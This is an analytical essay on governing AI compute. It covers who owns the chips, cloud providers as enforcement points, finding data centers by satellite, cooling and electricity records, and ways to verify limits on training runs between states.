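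Compute use is becoming more concentrated, however. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. It expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the total, and have about 80 percent within five years. That would take an enormous amount of money, and Epoch AI doubts that anyone could keep up the pace unless AI first sped up the whole economy. But even a few years of such growth would make a list of developers much more useful to a regulator than it is now.

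### Cloud providers as checkpoints

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so their suppliers could enforce a limit on them. A cloud provider has to know who is paying, how many chips the customer has, and for how long, so it can estimate how much training the customer could do. On the assumptions used earlier for DeepSeek-R1, 10,000 H100e rented for 30 days can perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider could report any customer whose rentals exceed a set total, ask what the chips are for, and cut off access if the customer breaks the rule. It could do this without physically inspecting the data center or seeing the customer's code.

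This information is incomplete, because a large rental could be for inference. Each provider also sees only its own share of a customer's compute. By 2026 Anthropic was renting from Amazon, Google, SpaceX and CoreWeave, so a regulator would have to combine the providers' reports. The method works only for companies that rent, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which together account for 48 percent of the five developers' compute by the estimates in the table. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly use their own chips, so they would be policing themselves.

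Export controls have already pushed the United States toward checking who uses rented compute, because a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent them in another country. On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued an interim final rule on remote access (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*). V³ Aware's *Trump administration issues end-user ID rule for overseas data centers* describes it as a requirement to identify end users, aimed at overseas data centers that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had argued that without a measure like this, the US government cannot know how China is using rented compute.

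The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June, takes a gentler approach. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), but providers have good reasons not to.

Revenue is the most obvious reason not to expect cloud companies to look hard for grounds to turn customers away. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, calculate that a 100 MW data center with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month. Nscale, a British cloud company, has about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times story summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). One of the deals will give Tencent 6,000 Nvidia chips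 in Indonesia, or roughly 15,000 H100 equivalents.

Providers also profit from what the developers do with the chips. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Anthropic's cloud partners reportedly received $360 million in 2025, or 8 percent of Anthropic's total revenue, as their share of the revenue from selling access to its models. A provider that reported Anthropic for an illegal training run would damage its own investment.

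These incentives matter less when compute is scarce. Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, so a provider that drops one customer can quickly find another. Cloud providers could therefore be fairly reliable at enforcing rules against a single customer, especially if they face penalties for ignoring violations. They would have much more to lose from a general cap that reduced demand from all their customers, and would be less likely to enforce one willingly.

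### Newer owners and host states

Several companies outside the five hyperscalers now own large numbers of chips. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. SpaceX, which acquired SpaceXAI, built clusters for its own models and now rents part of them to competitors. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. Google also rents from SpaceX, even though it owns more AI chips than anyone else.

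Developers may become owners too. Anthropic was planning to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026 instead of only renting them. If it buys enough of them, Google and Amazon will have less influence over it, and a cap that relied on cloud providers would have to cover Anthropic directly.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, and China 14 percent. The European Union had less than 5 percent. A government can tax, inspect or close a data center on its territory, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that it is easier to regulate a company that has invested capital there than one that provides services from abroad. A cluster's location does not determine who benefits from it, though, because customers can use many of these systems remotely, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025)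 points out.

The Gulf states want to have some of the largest clusters. Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners, has a planned capacity of 1 GW. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data center in the UAE takes about 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 months in the United States, partly because officials can order state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. Their estimate does not include delays from the war in Iran. A US–UAE project would be subject to both governments because it would have American chips and an American customer on Emirati land. The US government would keep a good deal of control through the chips, but an inspector would need Emirati permission to enter.

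Malaysia is a harder case because Chinese companies build there. Alibaba said in September that it would expand its data centers in Malaysia, the UAE, Germany and France, and open its first cloud regions in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand*). Smaller Chinese AI developers have also been considering renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Reuters story (2026, *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports*). A US-China agreement that covered only the two countries' own territory would leave out these sites, and companies from both countries could move work to them.

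### China's share

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is the best-studied large AI site in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its capacity from satellite images. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on and around the buildings and used the amount of heat the units could remove as a guide to how much power the computers could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI servers, 286 MW in all, and three of them were running. They then estimated which chips Huawei could have installed, based on its sales and a four-month delay between sale and use, and arrived at about 113,000 Huawei chips, equal to 81,000 H100e.

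Horinger had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 when the estimate was published in November. Colossus 2 has grown since, and the ratio is 5.5 percent using its end-of-November figure of 1.475 million H100e. Horinger should reach 104,000 H100e when its fourth building starts up, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects for late December, and 141,000 in early 2028.

The estimate could be off by a lot, since its 90 percent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Nobody outside has seen which chips are in the racks. Horinger may also be a poor guide to the largest Chinese sites. Cottier and Bye found two others that probably match or slightly exceed it, VNET's at Ulanqab and Huawei's at Wuhu. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that the developer Z.ai has finished a 1 GW data center with only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. The report rests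 on one unnamed source. If that gigawatt is all IT power and the site has as much compute per megawatt as Horinger, it would hold about 480,000 H100e when full, six times Horinger's capacity and a third of Colossus 2's. DeepSeek has reportedly planned another site of about 1 GW at Ulanqab, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

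Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e. China's share as a host state is higher, at 14 percent, probably because that figure comes from a database of known clusters instead of chip sales. Neither figure includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews, summarizing the South China Morning Post, puts that at another 1 million H100e in 2026, about as much as Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The projection came out three weeks before the American rule on remote access, which could considerably reduce the amount rented.

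China is short of chips rather than buildings. Everlyn and colleagues put its total data center capacity at over 24 GW, against 56 GW in the United States, a far smaller gap than the one in AI compute.

### The chip supply chain

The start of the supply chain has the fewest companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe ASML, TSMC and Nvidia as a chokepoint. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed next to the processor to feed it data quickly, and three companies make almost all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Nvidia is less of a bottleneck than it looks.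 It had sold over 13 million of the world's 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but a rich customer can design its own chip and have TSMC make it, as Google does with its TPUs.

A limit on chip production could take effect quickly, because most AI compute is new. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the compute that existed at the end of the year had arrived during it. If TSMC had stopped making AI chips at the start of 2025, the world would have ended the year with a third of the compute it had, plus any chips that were already on their way to customers. But a production limit would not remove chips from a company that already has enough for a dangerous training run, and the largest sites may well have that many.

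China has been building a separate supply chain. SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, makes all of Huawei's high-volume chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei produced 805,000 AI chips in 2025, up from 507,000 the year before. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's output of total compute at about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Memory is the main constraint, because export controls keep Huawei from buying enough HBM abroad. Chinese HBM production is growing, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to shrink to 11 times Huawei's supply in 2028. By then Nvidia will also get nine times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte, which would leave Huawei with about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would reach 11 percent of Nvidia's.

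The Western chokepoint will therefore probably hold for the next few years, as long as the United States keeps using it. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. China also has some leverage. Goujon and colleagues rate it as dominant in critical raw materials, which all chip makers need, and ahead in energy.

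### Whether fewer parties make agreement easier

Advocates of limits often see the small number of companies as an advantage, as *Keep the Future Human* does. Having fewer companies makes inspection cheaper, but whether it also makes an agreement easier depends on how the parties are related.

If ASML, TSMC or the memory companies stopped supplying AI chip production, the others could not easily make up for it. In principle, a limit on new chips therefore needs the consent of only one link in the supply chain and the government behind it. This dependence helps anyone who wants a limit, but it also leads customers at the end of the chain to try to build their own, as China is doing, and they have more reason to do so each time supply is restricted.

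Companies can choose among several countries when deciding where to build data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranked ten countries by how much a 100 MW data center would be worth to its owner in each, and the United States and the UAE ranked highest. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. They also estimate that companies should be willing to pay at least double the US price of electricity to open a year sooner. These estimates suggest that a country that limited construction alone would lose much of it to other countries, and that a country would gain by staying out of an agreement. For a limit to work, all the plausible host countries would have to join, or the United States would have to apply the limit to its companies and chips wherever they are.

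Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that hosting compute could give a country something like the influence that OPEC's members have over oil. They argue that even a single-digit share of the world's supply would be enough if the country could credibly threaten to take it offline. Their advice is meant for democracies that want a say over AI, and they do not discuss a cap on compute. Under a cap, small hosts such as the UAE would have a reason to demand something in return for joining, so more parties have bargaining power than the shares suggest. The companies that already own most of the world's AI compute might accept a limit on new chips, because it would raise the rent on existing ones, much as OPEC's production cuts raise the price of the oil its members still sell. A limit on training would not benefit these companies in the same way, since it reduces demand for compute.

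The imbalance in compute between the United States and China makes it hard to choose the terms of a limit. A freeze on each country's total compute would keep most of the American lead, so China would have little reason to sign. Equal totals would require the United States to switch off most of what it has built or let China catch up. A ceiling on the size of any one training run is easier to present as fair, because it is the same for both countries, and a country with a twentieth of the compute can still reach it. The ceiling would restrict American developers more, since they are planning the largest runs, but they would no longer have to worry about a Chinese competitor exceeding it, as long as both sides could find each other's clusters. Horinger, at 81,000 H100e, is already slightly below the 100,000 at which the MIRI draft considers a site hard to hide.

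## Detecting a large data center from outside

Epoch AI's database, the source of most of the site figures above, is also the best public test of how much outsiders can learn about a data center without permission. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts combine news reports, public records and commercial satellite images. Intelligence agencies presumably have better tools, but they do not publish their results or errors.

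### Finding the site

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news, social media and other people's databases, and turns to satellite images once it has a rough location. It first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. After reading that some of them were in Madison County, the analysts looked over images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings on it because they resembled Amazon's in Indiana. The analysts also came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in an Ohio business park.

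From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI relies on three features that, in combination, set a modern AI data center apart:

- Cooling equipment stands around the building or on its roof, because the chips give off too much heat for equipment that fits indoors. It usually appears as rectangular units with fans on top.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, form a row of rectangular units along the side of the building.
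- A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on top, while in China a building often covers it and only the cables show. Even sites that generate their own power almost always get a grid connection eventually.

Public records provide much of the information missing from the images. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air quality permit, and many local governments post the documents online. A permit gives at least the number and size of the generators. The application may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Total generator capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak power, but the largest AI data centers increasingly install backup for much less than their peak power.

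Epoch AI dates the stages of construction using free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, which are blurry but frequent enough to show when land clearing starts and when roofs go on. It buys sharper images, ideally with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, to count fans.

### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a data center's cooling capacity indicates how much computing equipment it can run. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the site's power:

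IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for the heat from power supplies and lighting that the cooling equipment also has to remove. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power, and peak PUE is that ratio at full capacity. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI sets this ratio at 1.2 if a hyperscaler runs the site and at 1.4 if another company does.

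The worked example is a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, which has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry's standard conversion is three gallons per minute to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat, so that flow corresponds to 211.7 MW, which is within 1 percent of the model's estimate.

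That match confirms the cooling capacity, not the power of the computers. The site's entry in the database, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building. Dividing 210.5 MW by an overhead between 1 and 1.2 gives at least 175 MW, so an analyst with only the image and the formulas would have estimated more than twice the database figure. The gap may exist because Google installed spare towers or runs its towers well below their rated capacity.

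Estimating compute from power requires another assumption, about which chips the data center contains. If the owner has not disclosed them, Epoch AI looks at which chips the company was acquiring and assumes that they go into use three months after sale. It then divides the IT power by the power needed per chip, which is more than the chip's own rated power because servers also contain processors, memory and networking equipment. For many servers, Epoch AI calculates the power needed per chip by multiplying the chip's rated power by 1.74.

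The Omaha entry shows how much an estimate of computing power depends on the assumed chip. The first building, which started up in April 2024, accounts for 40,000 H100e. The third, which Epoch AI thinks started up in June 2026, has the same 79 MW but accounts for 111,000 H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that Google filled it with newer TPUs. Because nobody could identify the chips from the roof, a limit stated in megawatts would be considerably easier to check from outside than one stated in FLOP/s.

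### How large the errors are

According to manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be as much as double or half the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. The errors Epoch AI has seen are smaller. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that value. But Epoch AI had tuned the model using the reference data, so it might do worse on a new site.

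Epoch AI's general margin for IT power is a factor of 1.4, so a site it lists at 100 MW has an 80 percent chance of having between 71 and 140 MW. For computing capacity, it uses a factor of 1.3 for the record-holding sites and 1.5 for the rest, about which it has less information. It expects its start-up dates to be right to within three months for the record holders and six months for the others. The power estimates are accurate enough to tell a 1 GW campus from a 100 MW one, but not to reliably detect a site that exceeds a 500 MW treaty cap by 20 percent.

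Epoch AI compared power estimates for Stargate Abilene from six sources, including direct reports and its own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. For all eight buildings together, the range is 1.1 to 1.5 GW. Few sites have as much public documentation as Abilene, so the figures for most others must be less certain.

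The worst published mistake was at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. The analysts took its cooling equipment for evaporative cooling towers, and the model estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. A similar misreading that raised the estimate by only 40 or 50 percent might well have gone unnoticed.

The method does not work on some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover this design, though Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

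### How much of the world's compute has turned up

Epoch AI estimates its coverage by comparing the compute at the sites it has found with a world total based on chip sales. In November 2025, it had found 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100e, roughly 15 percent of the world total. Coverage reached 26 percent at the end of March 2026, 44 percent in September, and 46 percent on December 3. The compute it had located grew much faster than these percentages suggest, because the world total was also growing. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

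The December figure for the share of the world's AI compute that Epoch AI has found has a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent.

The other half may be missing because of how Epoch AI searches, rather than because it is hidden. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, has concentrated on the United States, uses only open sources, and misses many sites under 100 MW. It also mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, although some of these may hold AI chips. Coverage tripled in 13 months mainly because the analysts kept adding sites, from 13 to about 99, so the percentage reflects their effort as much as how visible data centers are. They think that few of the missing sites are larger than the ones they have found, but that they have probably missed at least one past record holder, perhaps outside the United States.

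The remaining sites will take more work per unit of compute. The 99 known sites had 15.7 GW of IT power at the end of November, or about 160 MW each. If the missing 54 percent of compute needs the same power per unit, it uses around 18 GW. That would be about 370 sites of 50 MW or 1,800 sites of 10 MW. An inspectorate could visit the known sites quickly but would still have several times as many left to find.

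The gap shows that nobody can yet confirm the world total by adding up known sites. Chip designers had sold about 20.2 million H100e by the end of 2025, so 1% of that total is more than 200,000 H100e, twice the size at which a site becomes hard to hide, according to the MIRI draft. A secret cluster of that size would be too small to notice given the uncertainty of the estimate.

### Chips without a known owner

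Investigators can also use sales records to look for missing compute. Koopmanschap and Barten report that by July 2026, Epoch AI had traced about 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e to named owners. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving on the order of a million H100e unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding.

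The bound is only partly reassuring, because a million H100e is about as much compute as all of Stargate Abilene. A cluster of that size in one place would need around a gigawatt and would be conspicuous, so the chips are more likely to be spread across many smaller sites. Whether an owner could link those sites for a single training run is a separate question. The sales data is also incomplete, since Epoch AI has weaker information on purchases before 2023.

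Tracing a chip to its owner does not reveal where it is, either. Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, and a regulator that knew this would still have to ask Google for the addresses. But it would know whom to ask and roughly how much computing capacity the sites should have in total. Sales records are therefore more useful than images for checking that a list of sites is complete, since images can only show that particular sites exist.

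### The size at which satellite detection fails

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. They argue that finding undeclared chips will be the first task to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. They examine the cooling equipment at three sizes of facility, from largest to smallest.

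| Facility size | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | How far it stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Clearly, on a building of only about 2,000 m² |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Little, since hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor air-conditioning units | Not at all, since 43% of US commercial buildings have similar ones |

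Cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. In the US, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 m² have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. A compact building with a row of towers is therefore unusual enough to spot in satellite images. A data center using a tenth of the power has no towers and looks like thousands of other buildings.

The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes mainly from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025, which recognized every data center in its sample above 10 MW and missed the four below, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to show where between 3 and 10 MW the method stops working. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge relying on this single analysis, and that more effort or an intelligence agency's resources might find smaller sites. The result also doesn't measure how many warehouses and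 factories the classifier would flag by mistake, which would matter just as much in a search of a whole country.

Koopmanschap and Barten understate Epoch AI's coverage. They give it as 15 percent of the 20.2 million H100e, but that percentage dates from November 2025 and was a share of a smaller world total. Coverage had reached 26 percent by the end of March, and Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported 27 percent in July, the month Koopmanschap and Barten published their paper.

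How much this detection limit matters depends on where governments set the cap on training. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would prohibit training runs above 10^27 FLOP. On the assumptions used earlier for DeepSeek-R1, a site with 10,000 H100e would take more than three years to reach that, so a regulator could ignore smaller sites for now. The MIRI draft would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100e could reach in 12 days. Governments that adopted the stricter cap would have to find sites that satellite images probably can't identify, which explains why the MIRI draft relies heavily on declarations, chip tracking and human sources.

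All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide a data center. Deliberate hiding adds enough uncertainty that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

### Checking what companies say

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even very large ones may look too generic for an analyst to recognize without already knowing where they are. Its author, a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's database, studied two known sites in detail, mostly with images from Google Earth and Sentinel-2.

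This seems to conflict with Koopmanschap and Barten mostly because the two describe different tasks. Deciding whether a particular building is a data center is easier than searching a country for buildings to examine. Epoch AI's practice fits the federation's view, since Epoch usually knows which county or city to look in before it opens the images.

The first case was a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, which the Emirati company Khazna announced on October 15, 2024. Khazna said it had broken ground, and an image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It also first promised to be operating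 by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

The second case was Colossus 1 in Memphis, where the analyst identified each part of the site and checked it against public documents. The most useful result concerned the gas turbines. According to the federation, the company had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but campaigners photographed 35 from a plane in April 2025. After complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12, within its new limit of 15 permanent turbines. Verification of a compute limit would work the same way on a larger scale, with outsiders checking a count against a legal limit and pressing the owner to comply.

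The study also responds to Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they draw. The federation accepts that images can't show the chips. As a partial solution, it suggests photographing a data hall before the roof goes on, when the foundations may show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install. An inspectorate would need to photograph sites during construction or buy archived images later. Cloudy regions are harder to cover, and a recent high-resolution image can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars. Thermal images could help show whether a finished building is running. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 takes them at a resolution of 3.5 meters, which the federation thinks is probably sharp enough to be useful.

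### What electricity records add

The local utility was a better source on Colossus 1's power supply than the cooling equipment was. Epoch AI's cooling estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The utility had published the capacities of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW, and an analyst inferred that a third, similar in size to the larger one, would also supply about 150 MW. In May 2025 the utility confirmed that the site was receiving 150 MW and would get another 150 MW that fall, for a total of 300 MW.

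Electricity meters also show how much power a site is using, whereas cooling equipment shows only how much it could use. If a government ordered a data center to shut down, the meter would show within the hour whether the owner had complied. The meter would be much less useful for checking compliance with a rule that banned training but allowed inference, because both use power and inspectors would have to go inside the site to tell them apart.

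The most helpful clue for finding unknown sites is that data centers run day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. Koopmanschap and Barten find that a steady load of 10 MW is visible in a utility's records, but that several other kinds of customer also have steady loads of that size. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW, some as large as 500 MW. Metal smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals also run continuously. Heim and Pilz estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, probably an undercount, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A 0.1 MW cluster would be hidden among millions of American businesses with refrigerators or other equipment that never switches off.

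Electricity records are most useful when combined with images. A customer drawing 10 MW could be a paper mill, and a plain building with cooling towers could be a food plant, but an unexplained load at a building with cooling towers and no obvious product would justify a visit. The two sources are also independent, so an error in one is unlikely to recur in the other.

Utility records are becoming less complete, however, because some data centers use behind-the-meter power, which is generated on site. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas plants dedicated to US data centers. Developers will probably not build all of it, but a campus that runs on its own gas plant may appear in the utility's records late or not at all. A US regulator can fill much of this gap with other evidence, since gas turbines need air permits and are visible from above,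 and the gas supplier meters its deliveries.

Unlike satellite images, which anyone can buy, electricity records have to come from the utility. A national regulator could require American utilities to report every steady load above a few megawatts, but a foreign inspector would need the host government's consent to see such records. They could therefore help a country enforce its own limit sooner than they could help it check whether a rival is complying.

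### Closed states

Much of Epoch AI's accuracy in the United States depends on local governments publishing permits, utilities answering questions, and companies telling investors what they are building. Epoch AI finds that the rules on publishing such documents vary widely in other countries, and without these documents it has little idea what an owner plans to build next.

At Huawei's campus in Horinger, Cottier and Bye found nearly identical three-story buildings in three zones. Those in the north zone had far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that this zone probably does not house powerful AI chips. To find out which of the other buildings were running, they looked for water vapor above the towers and for colored "ghosts" around the cooling fans, which appear in satellite images when the blades are moving. Epoch AI also used cars parked in front of one building as evidence,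 and it took the completion date of another from a local government notice. Outsiders can therefore still learn a good deal about data centers in China, at least while local officials want to announce their progress.

The estimate of Horinger's compute is still much less certain than the estimates for American sites, as the wide range given earlier suggests. Owners can also be harder to identify than buildings. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another campus in Inner Mongolia, with about 123,000 H100e, and says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance.

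Only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's September database were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps the data, attributes this to the limits of open sources and warns against reading it as a sign of where companies are building. Coverage is probably worse in China than in the world as a whole, though perhaps not by a large factor, because Chinese companies own only about 5 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger, Ulanqab and Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei add up to about 334,000 H100e, or 30 percent of the 1.12 million that it attributed to China at the end of 2025. China's stock has grown since then, which would lower the share, but including Huawei's campus at Wuhu would raise it.

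A bigger worry is that this record comes from a time when building a large data center was legal and prestigious. Khazna and Huawei publicized their campuses to get the attention of customers and investors. Under a cap, the announcements that Epoch AI starts from would probably become rarer, and analysts would have to rely on searching images, which the federation considers a weak approach. Intelligence agencies would keep their other sources, but outsiders would find it harder to check the agencies' conclusions.

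An agreement could offset some of this by requiring each country to declare its sites. Inspectors would then use satellite images to check a list of sites instead of compiling one, and the images are much better suited to checking. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has a team that does this kind of work for nuclear safeguards. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for undeclared sites only once, when the agreement began.

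## Checking what the chips inside are used for

An inspector who has found a data center, counted its chips and read its electricity meter still does not know whether the owner is keeping to a limit on training. Chips used to answer customers' questions during the day can be used to run researchers' experiments at night or train the next model, and the owner can switch between these uses just by loading different software. When several companies share a site, as SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic do at Colossus 2, even the owner may not know what a tenant is using its chips for.

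### Why training is hard to tell from use

In pretraining, thousands of chips process data in sync and constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights, known as gradients. During inference, smaller groups of chips work separately and send out little except text. If developers used chips only for pretraining and inference, a verifier might be able to tell the two apart by their network traffic and power use.

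Reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, also uses inference. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as fixing a faulty program, and a grader scores them. The training software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the updated model tries again. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference, and it often takes more computing than adjusting the weights. Developers also use finished models to write training data for new ones. Letting a model work longer on each answer, the other source of recent gains, involves no training.

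This complicates rules about single large training runs. Suppose a rule bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a developer uses 5 × 10^23 on pretraining, followed by ten rounds of reinforcement learning at 10^23 each. The total is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which breaks the rule. But if 80 percent of the compute in each round is used to produce attempts, and the regulator counts that as inference, the total is only 7 × 10^23. Even with a clear definition, the verifier has to add up rounds that may be months apart and on different clusters. Scher and Thiergart designed their checks around pretraining but warned that agreements might later have to focus on inference or on training after pretraining.

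Experiments are even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers need compute to test their ideas, which gives inspectors something to look for, but a forbidden experiment may use only a tiny fraction of a cluster.

### What a verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues break the problem into four claims: the owner did the work it declared, that work complied with the rules, the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and nobody has a large undeclared cluster. The last is the search problem discussed in the previous section. A cheat would target whichever claim the verifier checks least well, so a scheme is about as strong as its weakest check.

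Each of the six proposed layers of verification could in principle support all four claims on its own. The layers are designed for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and most could miss anything much smaller.

### Records made by the chips

The most revealing layer uses security features inside the AI chips. With "secure boot", a chip starts only if its basic software is an approved version. That software could log each job and sign a certificate listing the code, data and starting weights used to produce a given model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets a verifier run an agreed test on encrypted material and see only the result.

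The owner would keep its models and data secret but would have to run system software that a rival had approved and that the owner could not switch off. The chip's designer might have to disclose much of the design so that the verifier could look for back doors. To confirm that the manufactured chips match the design, the verifier would take a random sample apart layer by layer and scan it under a microscope.

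Some of the technology needed to check what chips are used for already exists. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run safety tests confidentially. Baker and colleagues doubt that it would withstand an attack by a state. A graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020, and researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's equivalent technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after they have made the chip.

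### Network taps

A network tap is a separate device that copies some of the data passing between servers. A large undeclared training run should show up as heavy traffic beyond what the declared work would produce, and a detailed enough record of the traffic would let the verifier check whether the cluster ran the declared code. The owner would have to leave this traffic unencrypted or share the keys, and accept a device in its network that could be used for spying. Because of that risk, both sides would need to vet the device's design and inspect samples.

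The amount of data is a serious obstacle. A tap on a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, or about 260,000 drives in a month, so the device would have to keep only random samples or analyze the data as it passes. Taps between individual chips would capture more, but those links are about ten times faster, and Nvidia's are proprietary, so manufacturers would have to redesign them.

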